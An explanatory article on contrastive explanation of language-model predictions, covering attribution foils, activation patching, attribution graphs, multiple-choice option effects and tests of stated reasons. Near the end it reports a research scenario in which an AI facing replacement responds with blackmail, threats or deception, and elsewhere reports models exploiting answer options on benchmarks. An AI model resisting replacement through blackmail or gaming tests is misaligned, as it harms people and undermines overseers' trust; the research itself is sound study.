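To test the scores, Yin and Neubig needed cases where they knew in advance which word should matter. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the name should explain why the model chose "herself" rather than "himself". They wrote rules to find the relevant word in 11 kinds of sentence, then checked how high each method ranked it.

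One measure, the *mean reciprocal rank*, is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant word, averaged over many sentences. A method that always ranks a relevant word first scores 1. The table shows some results for gradient × input on GPT-2.

| Correct and incorrect word | Average distance to the evidence (tokens) | Random scores | Without a foil | With a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help **herself** / himself | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
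| A sketch of lights **doesn't** / don't appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Those lucky **guys** / guy | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| This **mouse** / mice | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Jeffrey **hasn't** / haven't | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Without a foil, the method did worse than random scores on the first three but very well on the last two. In those two, the evidence is usually the word just before the prediction, which the method tends to favour anyway. Across all 11 kinds of sentence, the foil helped in seven and hurt in the four where the evidence was closest to the prediction.

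The improvement also depended on the model. On GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, adding a foil to gradient × input raised the mean reciprocal rank in only three of the 11 kinds of sentence. Erasure improved more consistently, in nine of the 11 kinds on each model. The test therefore supports naming a foil more strongly for some attribution methods than for others.

The test also assumes that a model relies on the word identified by the rules of grammar. In "Many people have hidden away", either "many" or "people" could lead the model to use a plural verb. A method that correctly showed a model relying on "many" would lose points. For this reason, the later paper *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) dropped two of the 11 kinds of sentence.

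### A small gain for readers

Yin and Neubig then tested whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw texts with the next word missing, along with two candidates, such as "herself" and "himself" or "wine" and "grape", and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student judged 40 texts for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. GPT-2 was right in half the texts, so a student who always chose the correct word would have predicted its choice only 50% of the time.

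| Explanation | Correct predictions | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | n/a |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil raised the accuracy of students' predictions by about 1.6 percentage points for gradient × input and 1.5 for erasure. After adjusting for differences among students and among word pairs, the estimated effect was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. Even the best explanation raised accuracy by only about 4 points over no explanation.

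Students rated erasure as much more useful with a foil than without, but their accuracy barely changed. As in Winikoff's survey, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how much it helped them. The explanations also helped little when GPT-2 chose the wrong word, which is when a developer most needs them. In those cases, the students were right 47% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

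### Sorting foils by the evidence against them

An explainer can't show a reader 50,000 comparisons, but many of them may rest on the same evidence. To test this, Yin and Neubig chose the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and compared each one with the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each fact, they took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and calculated a contrastive explanation for every foil in every sentence. They joined each foil's 500 explanations into one list of numbers and used a standard clustering algorithm to group foils with similar lists.

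The groups often matched grammatical categories. When the fact was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "man", one group contained lifeless or non-human things such as "fruit", "ship", "glass" and "sugar". For "page", one group was almost entirely plurals, such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The groups weren't just words with similar embeddings, since the nearest neighbours of "she" included "he", "we" and "it", and those of "fruit" were mostly foods, both singular and plural.

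The word "black" had two groups of foils, one of colours and one of words for places and peoples, such as "Asian", "Italian" and "Californian". Each group corresponds to a different question about why the model chose "black". In a sentence about general relativity, the word "relativity" helped explain why GPT-2 chose "black" over another colour, presumably because the sentence was about black holes. In a sentence about the American Negro Academy, the relevant comparison was with other words for peoples.

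Some groups were less informative. One group of foils for "five" contained "the", "to", "a", "in" and other frequent words that share little except that they aren't numbers. Even this group is useful, because it separates the question "why a number?" from "why this number?" An explainer could take one foil from each group and give a few explanations that cover most of the reasons the model predicted a word.

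### Following the lead through the layers

Gradients and erasure treat the model as a single step from input to output. Ferrando and colleagues instead split the lead between the model's layers. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each position in the text has a running list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The final logits are weighted sums of this list, so the lead is also a sum:

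lead = lead from the initial list + lead added by layer 1 + lead added by layer 2 + …

Each layer's contribution can also be divided among the positions the layer copied information from. But after a few layers, the list at one position contains information from other words. Ferrando and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each list comes from each input word, a method they call *ALTI-Logit*. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 points to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first list and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points. To include a foil, they calculate a word's contribution to both logits and take the difference.

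On the BLiMP sentences and two other sets, ALTI-Logit ranked the expected words higher than the gradient and erasure methods did. Its advantage over a simpler version that ignores how the model mixes information between words was clearest when the expected words were far from the verb. In one sentence where GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit highlighted the subject, "report". The other three methods did not, and their results differed from each other. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to choose the ungrammatical word when the expected words contributed little to the grammatical word's lead.

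The same sum can identify parts of the network that promote one word over another. One unit in GPT-2 promoted singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", such as "movie" over "movies" in "William described this". A score for "movie" alone would have mixed this unit's effect with the effects of units that promote nouns in general.

The experiments used versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The method also divides up the numbers but doesn't change anything in the model to check that they have the stated effect. Ferrando and colleagues recommend it as a debugging tool to use alongside others.

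### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test on newer models. They collected mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters made on four benchmarks, which covered instructions, mathematics, programming and long agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the wrong token's lead over the alternative back to the input.

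In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare and forbade commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The explanation compared the comma with the foil "and". The word "commas" in the instructions didn't count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the explained cases, the most common pattern was that a relevant word had too little effect.

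In most of the instruction, programming and agent tasks that Tan and colleagues analysed, a heatmap of the input was enough to suggest a reason for the model's choice. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after they traced the chosen token's lead over the alternative through the layers. In one, the model had to continue a decimal for 1.0175 to the 20th power and chose the digit 0 instead of 1, and knowing which words in the prompt favoured 0 doesn't explain why the calculation went wrong.

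Readers also differ on what counts as a reason in a heatmap. Two annotators judged whether each case was explained. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the programming cases, the only ones they rechecked.

A more objective test masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong answer. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with the relevance method and 3.7 with a plain gradient. The test counts any change of answer as a success, so it shows that the masked tokens supported the wrong answer, but not that they favored it over the foil in particular.

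Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the smallest model's mistakes, and found that the wrong tokens' leads usually shrank or reversed while the instructions counted more strongly against those tokens. They take this as evidence that larger models fix errors for the right reasons. Part of the change may come from how they chose the cases, because they included only texts where the smallest model preferred the wrong token, and almost any other model would look better on those. The shift in the scores for instructions is harder to explain this way, especially as it was largest in the cases the larger models got right.

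All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Relevance propagation also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### The logit difference in activation patching

Researchers looking for a *circuit*, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, usually need a foil as well, and they build it into the number they measure. A standard method is *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter.

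The best-known example is the indirect-object task. *Attribution Patching* describes it with two prompts:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The right answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. The experimenter runs GPT-2 Small on the clean prompt and saves its internal values. They then run the corrupted prompt, replace the values at one layer and position with the saved ones, and measure

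logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Suppose the difference is 3 for the clean prompt and −3 for the corrupted one. If replacing the values at one place raises it from −3 to 0, that place carries enough information to close half the gap. If the difference stays at −3, patching that place alone closes none of the gap.

The measure leaves out, by design, whatever raises both names equally. Before the model can choose between Mary and John, it has to predict a name rather than a word like "the" or "him". Copying values between the prompts also does little to reveal this step, because both prompts call for a name and mention the same two people, so the copied values barely differ in this respect. The circuit therefore explains why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", but it isn't the full mechanism by which the model writes "Mary". To find the rest, an experimenter would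 need another foil, such as "the", and a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for a name.

The difference between two logits doesn't show which one changed. A patch that raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 gets the same score as one that lowers the logit for "John" by 2. The difference can also grow while the answer gets worse. Suppose the logits are 15 for "Mary", 12 for "John" and 11 for "the", and a patch changes the first two to 10 and 6. The difference has grown from 3 to 4, but the most likely next word is now "the". An experimenter should report the two logits separately and check which token has the highest logit overall.

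Ferrando and colleagues' layer-by-layer method produced similar results on this task without patching. They found large contributions to the logit difference in two late layers of GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified *attention heads*, small components that copy information between positions. Some of these heads respond to the correct name by raising its logit, and others by lowering it. The logit difference measures their net effect, so it can be small even when the heads have large opposing effects.

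### The average token in attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw a language model's calculation as a network of steps, called an *attribution graph*. The researchers train a second network to replace parts of the model with features, which are internal patterns that tend to have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a word starting with D". The graph links the input tokens to these features and the features to *output nodes*, which stand for possible next tokens. Each link records how much one node directly adds to another.

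An output node might seem to have no foil, but it does. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same algorithm and define the output node by taking the token's weights in the last layer and subtracting the average weights of all tokens. The logits are weighted sums, so the node measures the token's logit minus the mean logit. With V tokens in the vocabulary, this equals

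logit of the token − (sum of all logits) / V = average of (logit of the token − logit of k) over every token k

The graph therefore explains why the model scored a token higher than the average token. This is nearly the same as the mean contrast for image classifiers and has the same weakness. The weakness is worse here because most tokens in a vocabulary would make no sense in any given sentence.

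In their main example, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Suppose one internal feature detects that an article is due and adds 4 points to the logits of both "a" and "an", while a second feature represents "accountant" and adds 1 point to "an" alone. The graph measures each feature's effect on "an" relative to the mean logit over all 150,000 tokens. The first feature raises that mean by only 8/150,000, so it gets credit for almost all of its 4 points. This is about four times as much credit as the second feature gets, although the first contributes nothing to the choice of "an" over "a".

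In the actual graphs, only a small share of the influence on the output passed through features for the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passed through features for articles in general, which raise "a" and "an" together. Still, setting the planned-word features to zero made models that had correctly answered "an" less likely to do so, and multiplying them by five made models that had failed more likely to answer "an". The corresponding effects for "a", the more common article, were close to zero.

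Anyone who wants the narrower comparison can have it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide free software for making these graphs. By default, it includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. Users can also ask it to explain the difference between two logits. If a graph already contains nodes for both "an" and "a", subtracting a feature's direct links to them gives the same comparison, since the mean logit cancels:

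(logit of "an" − mean) − (logit of "a" − mean) = logit of "an" − logit of "a"

It is better to choose the difference before making the graph. The software usually prunes each graph to the nodes with the most influence on the outputs, and a feature that separates two close rivals may have too little influence on either one to be kept.

A graph can also miss the reason for a choice, regardless of which output node it uses. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention fixed, so their graphs show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the indirect-object task, the model may predict "Mary" because attention heads copy from the position of "Mary" and not from that of "John". The graph would then show the copying but not why the heads attended to one name over the other.

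### Choosing a foil token

When a model has made a mistake, the foil should be a token that would have avoided it. Tan and colleagues looked for one in three places, in this order:

1. the model's own ten most likely tokens at that point, taking the highest-ranked one that leads to a better continuation;
2. the ten most likely tokens of a larger model from the same family;
3. their own judgement of what would fit.

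They also required that replacing the wrong token with the foil and continuing the text produce a correct result. This check is worth copying because the second most likely token is often just as wrong as the first. They discarded pairs whose logits differed by less than 1, since rounding alone can change a difference by about 0.5.

The choice of foil may matter little among foils that would correct the same mistake. In each of 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible pairs of tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. The sample is small, and the result doesn't mean that any foil will do, because all the pairs addressed the same error. Asking why a model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" is a different question from asking why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

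When the model has made no mistake and nobody has named a foil, the explainer can choose foils that each differ from the word in one property. Comparing "herself" with "himself" explains the choice of gender, and comparing it with "themselves" explains the choice of number. Yin and Neubig's user study also suggests a way to find foils that a model often confuses with the fact. For each pair of words in a large text, they added up the probability that GPT-2 gave to each word where the other was correct, and kept the pairs for which both totals were high.

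The explainer should also check that the foil is a different word from the target, because vocabularies usually have separate tokens for a word with a capital letter or with a space in front of it. In the group of colours that Yin and Neubig found for "black", the most frequent foil was "Black", and comparing the two would explain the capitalisation rather than the choice of colour.

Choosing which position to explain can be as hard as choosing the foil. Tan and colleagues used four other language models to find the first wrong token in each text. At least two models picked out the same token in only 56% to 74% of cases, depending on the benchmark, though at least two were within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%. An explanation should quote the text up to the word it explains, so readers can see which decision it covers.

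### Word pieces and foils that were never close

A token often stands for more than one possible word. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, one internal feature promotes the token "acc", which can begin "accountant" but also "accident" or "accent". If "acc" is the foil, its logit reflects every continuation that starts this way, so the explanation can't single out one of those words as the alternative. If two words share their first token, their logit difference at that token is exactly zero, and the explainer has to compare them at the first token where they differ.

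Even the choice of a whole word can reflect a choice that comes later. Someone who asks why the model wrote "an" rather than "a" may want to know why it was going to write "accountant" rather than "bookkeeper". In one of Tan and colleagues' programming cases, the wrong token was "(a" and the foil was "(min". The useful question was why the program started counting from the first number it received instead of the smaller of two numbers. When the alternatives differ over several words, the explainer may need to compare whole answers.

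The formulas also produce a heatmap for any foil, however unlikely. The heatmap for "barking" rather than "xylophone" would probably have "from" near the top again, because a noun that doesn't fit the grammar loses for the same reasons as the average token. It wouldn't show that "xylophone" had almost no chance, so an explanation should give the foil's probability and rank next to the scores.

Sometimes there is no suitable foil. For 67% of the instruction failures and 68% of the agent failures, Tan and colleagues couldn't find one that met their standard, compared with 37% to 38% in mathematics and programming. They could analyse only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, and their findings may not hold for the rest. If no single token would have prevented the failure, explaining why the model chose one word over another won't explain why it failed.

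## When the options are listed in the prompt

A multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, so the explainer doesn't have to infer the foils or search a whole vocabulary for them. If a user describes an animal and asks whether it is A) a zebra, B) a horse or C) a tiger, the explainer can compare the logits of the letters A, B and C. But the list is also part of the model's input, so "horse" and "tiger" are input features as well as competitors of "zebra".

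### Why adding an option can change the odds between the others

In an ordinary classifier, each class's logit depends only on the input x. In a multiple-choice prompt, it also depends on the ordered list of options, L:

odds of A over B = e^(logit of A given x and L − logit of B given x and L)

Deleting an option from a prompt can change the odds between the remaining options, which deleting a class at a classifier's output never does. An experimenter can separate the effect of the option's text from the effect of competition in two steps. Ignoring the logit of "C" while leaving option C in the prompt removes only the competition. If also deleting the text of option C changes the odds of A over B, the change comes from how the model processes the prompt.

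The proof that adding competing classes can never shorten the shortest sufficient reason also fails here, because it assumes that the logits of the existing classes stay the same.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem with a survey question about how important family is. With all the options present, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the experimenter removes "not at all important", which had almost no probability, the figures might become 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, and "very important" would become less likely even though it has one fewer competitor.

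Economists say that choices satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* when the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this by asking 12 models to choose between two investments, then adding a third with a lower return and more risk than either. The odds between the first two changed in every model. The average scores correspond to a change by a factor of about 1.2 for the most stable model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 15 for the least stable, Gemma 4 31B. Still, when one of two investments had both a higher return and less risk, every model preferred it.

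Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a more controlled test on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They used customer requests and news articles for which both the correct label and its strongest rival had a probability of at least 5%. They then added a third label, tried the labels in every order, and repeated identical calls to measure how much the answers varied when the input stayed the same. The table shows the typical size of the change in the odds between the original two labels for Jev and two small models.

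| Model | How it scores the options | Change in odds from one added option |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Each one separately | Factor of 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Jev | Not public | Factor of 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | From a list in the prompt | Factor of 2 to 3 |

Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed Jev's odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, the factor was between 2 and 3. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the effect, but picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options seems to improve the model's accuracy but also make its odds unstable.

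### Answering from the options alone

The other options can even be the main reason for a choice. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models the answer options from multiple-choice tests but hid the questions. One hidden question was which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

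All 12 models in the study scored well above chance without seeing the questions. GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time on a school science test, where random guessing gives about 25%. Some of this success took real knowledge. When models tried to guess the hidden science question, their guess matched it in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

A model can also beat chance without reading the options if it favours a position that is correct more often than the others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, controlled for this using 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Removing the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone left 8,128. Given only the options for these, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but only because it answered "A" 92% of the time and A was correct slightly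 more often than the other letters. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% with almost no preference for any letter.

In a further test on 400 questions, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one position. GPT-5.6's added up to 201% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 143%. Sonnet also strongly preferred later positions, and its accuracy rose from 12% when the correct answer came first to 65% when it came last.

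The wording of the options also matters. On a Swiss law exam with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, both models scored 22.8% without the question, slightly below chance. In another test on the Ukrainian exam, Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8% without the question, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% with it. The original wrong options apparently helped the model because they looked less like real law.

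A model that does well when shown only the options may still use the question when it can see it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to detect reliance on the options alone and found none in 12 models. But newer models do use the options in addition to the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce an answer themselves. Picking the option closest to their own answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models went from wrong to right after seeing the options.

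The gain was smaller in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where six chatbots answered 150 questions correctly 86.9% of the time with five options and about 70% to 71% without. Options can also lower accuracy. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models were more accurate on questions about story characters' beliefs when the options were removed. With options, the models had generated justifications for them instead of working through the story. Removing the options did not help Qwen3-8B without reasoning, whose accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

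An explanation of a multiple-choice answer therefore has to treat the text of every option as a possible reason for the answer. A heatmap of only the question would miss what made the car engine stand out.

### More options, harder options and earlier options

Lee and Son (2026) separated the number of wrong options from their difficulty in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. The same 30 faulty sentences were used in lists of 4 to 100 sentences, with 1,000 random selections of error-free sentences for each list size. In one version all the error-free sentences were easy, and in the other their difficulty varied.

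| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Mixed, 4 options | Mixed, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

The number of options mattered much more when some of them were hard. On the longest mixed lists, HyperCLOVA X also chose one of the first ten sentences about 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared among them. An explanation of such a choice based only on spelling would leave out the sentence's position.

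Accuracy can fall for two reasons when the list of options grows. A new option may score higher than the correct one, as in any classifier, or the longer list may change how the model scores the old options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) increased the number of options from 5 to 160 and found that the correct answer's score fell sharply while the wrong answers' scores stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the model loses confidence in the correct answer. But their scores are log probabilities, which tend to fall when more options share the total probability, so this result alone isn't enough to distinguish the two reasons.

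In their other, more informative experiments, moving the correct option further down the list without changing the wrong ones made the models less likely to choose it, especially in long lists. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text barely changed two models' accuracy on one task and raised a third model's by an average of 6.4 points. On another task, it lowered the three models' accuracy by an average of 2.5 to 6.5 points. Prompt length therefore explains only part of the decline. Splitting 160 options into small groups and comparing the winners raised accuracy by about 20 points, as did combining answers from several random orders.

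Smaller increases have mixed effects. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), going from 5 to 11 options did not significantly change the accuracy of GPT-4o and the Llama models on mathematical problems, but it affected every model on a set of simple reasoning questions.

### Reasoning by elimination

People often answer multiple-choice questions by ruling out the wrong answers, and language models generate explanations that describe the same process. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) introduced a check using questions with two options. A model that can identify the correct option should also be able to identify the incorrect one, but the models' answers to the two questions often disagreed. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models were still poor at picking incorrect options, and suggested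 this is because their training consists mostly of correct answers.

A harder test replaces the correct answer with "none of the above", so the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), this lowered accuracy from about 63.2% to 28.5%. In *None of the Others* (2025), the relative drop ranged from 10% to 92.5% across models and datasets, and the smallest was for a reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Raman and colleagues found that a model of the same name and size was too reluctant to reject the whole list. It recognised 58% of the cases in which no option was correct, and it wrongly answered "none" in only about 6% of the cases in which one was.

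Most of these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But a model can be good at choosing the right answer and still be unreliable at identifying what is wrong with the others. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), even GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse when they had to accept or reject wrong answers with plausible justifications.

### Testing what a model says it ruled out

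When a model gives a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, an experimenter can add that fact to the option's description and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) did this with questions about people and films. Each prompt contained a question and four or six candidates with short profiles. The model chose a candidate, then named one it had ruled out and what was missing from its profile.

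A model's stated reason can affect its choice without being a good reason. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The test allowed this because it only required the missing kind of fact. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and gave the new sentence as its reason, even though the question wasn't about that film.

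The switch alone doesn't show that the missing fact mattered, because any new sentence might draw attention to a candidate. Rastogi therefore used two controls. The first added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. The second added each of the two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. In the example, only adding the relevant sentence to the rejected film's profile changed the choice.

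The results come from three groups of questions. The table gives an odds ratio for each comparison, followed by a p-value corrected for the 12 comparisons. The odds ratio is the number of questions on which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, divided by the number on which only the second did.

| Comparison | Four options | Four options, other models | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
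| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, in the rejected rival's profile | 3.57 (p = 0.021) | 1.67 (p = 1.00) | 2.13 (p = 0.149) |
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, in an unmentioned candidate's profile | 2.83 (p = 0.243) | 3.25 (p = 0.245) | 4.40 (p = 0.017) |
| Named fact, rejected rival against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (p = 0.243) | 0.83 (p = 1.00) | 2.04 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected rival against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (p = 0.349) | 1.22 (p = 1.00) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

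The first odds ratio, 3.57, comes from 25 questions on which only the named fact changed the choice and 7 on which only the irrelevant sentence did. The two sentences had the same result on the other 90% or so of questions. The effect remained when Rastogi left out any one of the three models, but it was not significant with six options or with the second group of models. Neither result proves that the effect was absent, since both estimates point in the same direction and the two sentences had different results on few questions.

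The strongest result involves an irrelevant sentence rather than the named fact. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected rival but not to the unmentioned candidate on 36 questions, and the reverse happened on only 9. One likely cause is that the rival started closer to winning, with an average probability of 0.14 compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned candidate. Rastogi tried to test this on candidates with similar starting probabilities, but almost all the suitable questions came from one model and only nine were informative. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, an experimenter could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the model's stated reason was true.

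The two kinds of sentence differed in more than the named fact, since the relevant ones also read more naturally in context. In the one-third of four-option questions where the two kinds were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. A failure to switch is also hard to interpret, because the rival option may have had other defects that the model didn't mention.

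In about 32% of specific rejections, the stated reason was that the profile lacked something it in fact contained. Rastogi excluded these from the experiment because there was nothing to add to the profile.

All six models are open and small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and four are Qwen models or are built on them. The results may not hold for the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Why four against six options is not a clean comparison

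The first and last columns of the table cover the same three models but different questions, so they are not a class-set ablation. The experiment required an unmentioned candidate whose profile lacked the named fact. Such a candidate is easier to find among six than among four, so 43.5% of the attempted six-option questions passed all the checks, compared with 32.1% of the four-option ones. The models had first answered 72.9% of the retained four-option questions correctly, and 48.0% of the six-option ones. The difference between the columns could come from the number of options, the choice of questions or the models' confidence.

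A clean ablation would use the same questions with four candidates and with six. The experimenter would keep the four original candidates, their order, their profiles and the inserted sentences, and decide in advance which two profiles to edit. They would then add two candidates at the end of the list, repeat every edit, and compare the effects question by question. If the model names a different rival when it sees six options, that is worth recording, but the experimenter should still edit the original rival's profile.

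Two more versions of the test would help explain any difference. One would add the same amount of text without adding candidates, to measure the effect of a longer prompt. The other would keep all six candidates in the prompt but ignore the logits of the two new letters, to separate the effect of competition from the effect of listing more candidates. Repeating the test with different added candidates and orders would show whether the result depends on which two were added or on the order.

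### A protocol for checking a stated reason for rejection

1. Save the exact prompt, including the order of the options, and record the chosen option, the rejected one and the stated reason. Ask the same question again several times to see how often the choice changes without any edit.
2. Check the reason against the text. If the rejected option already has the fact that the model called missing, the stated reason is false and no experiment is needed.
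3. Add the missing fact to the rejected option and ask again in a new conversation, keeping everything else the same.
4. Replace the added fact with an irrelevant sentence that is about as long and reads as naturally.
5. Add each sentence to an option the model didn't mention, preferably one whose starting probability was close to the rejected option's.
6. Repeat the test on many questions and with several option orders. Read a sample of the answers by hand, because software can misread them. Rastogi's first program recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.
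7. Compare the edits. If the missing fact moves the choice to the rejected option more often than the irrelevant sentence does, the model is sensitive to that fact. If both sentences move it equally often, the edit itself may be responsible. Neither result establishes why the model rejected the option the first time, since each new prompt leads to a new decision.

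## Explaining a whole answer when no alternatives are listed

An *open-ended output* is free text or an action for which nobody listed the alternatives in advance. Most of what language models write is open-ended. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a safe without the code, and it refuses. It could have explained how to do it, answered in part, asked whose safe it was or suggested a locksmith. Comparing single tokens often doesn't help explain the refusal, because a refusal and a helpful reply can both start with "I".

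The explainer therefore has to build the set of classes first. They choose which part of the output to explain, collect alternatives to it, and merge the ones that mean the same thing. Then they measure how changes to the input shift the odds between the resulting groups.

### Choosing what to explain

The fact being explained can be a single claim, a whole reply, a type of reply such as a refusal, or an action. If a reply about a painkiller gives a maximum dose of eight tablets, the alternatives to that claim are other numbers or no number. The alternatives to a refusal are all the replies that don't refuse. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The alternatives to an agent's action are the other things it could have done at that moment, including asking for permission and stopping.

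A long reply contains many decisions with different reasons, so it is usually clearer to explain a few of its claims separately. The explainer also has to decide whether to keep the text before a claim and regenerate only the rest, or to regenerate the whole reply. They learn why the model made the claim after that beginning if they keep the text, and why the reply contained the claim at all if they regenerate everything. For example, a number almost inevitably follows "The maximum dose is", but the model might not have written those words if the user had asked a different question.

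### Three ways to build the alternatives

The simplest way to choose an alternative is to ask the user what answer they expected. This gives the right alternative to compare against, but it may be an answer the model would never write.

The second way is to run the same prompt many times and read the replies. This shows what the model does when it doesn't refuse. The results depend on the sampling settings, especially the *temperature*, so the explainer should use the same settings as the original conversation. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, a method described in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), steers a model towards replies with different meanings. It can find alternatives with fewer samples, but the counts no longer show how often the model would normally give each one. The explainer can use this method to list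 the alternatives, then count how often each appears in ordinary samples.

The third way is to define a property that the foil must have, such as "gives at least one usable instruction". *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a company is about to replace it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. The paper defined six kinds of response and used another language model to sort the responses into them: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal and acceptance. Definitions like these let other people repeat the count and can include a kind of response that hasn't appeared yet.

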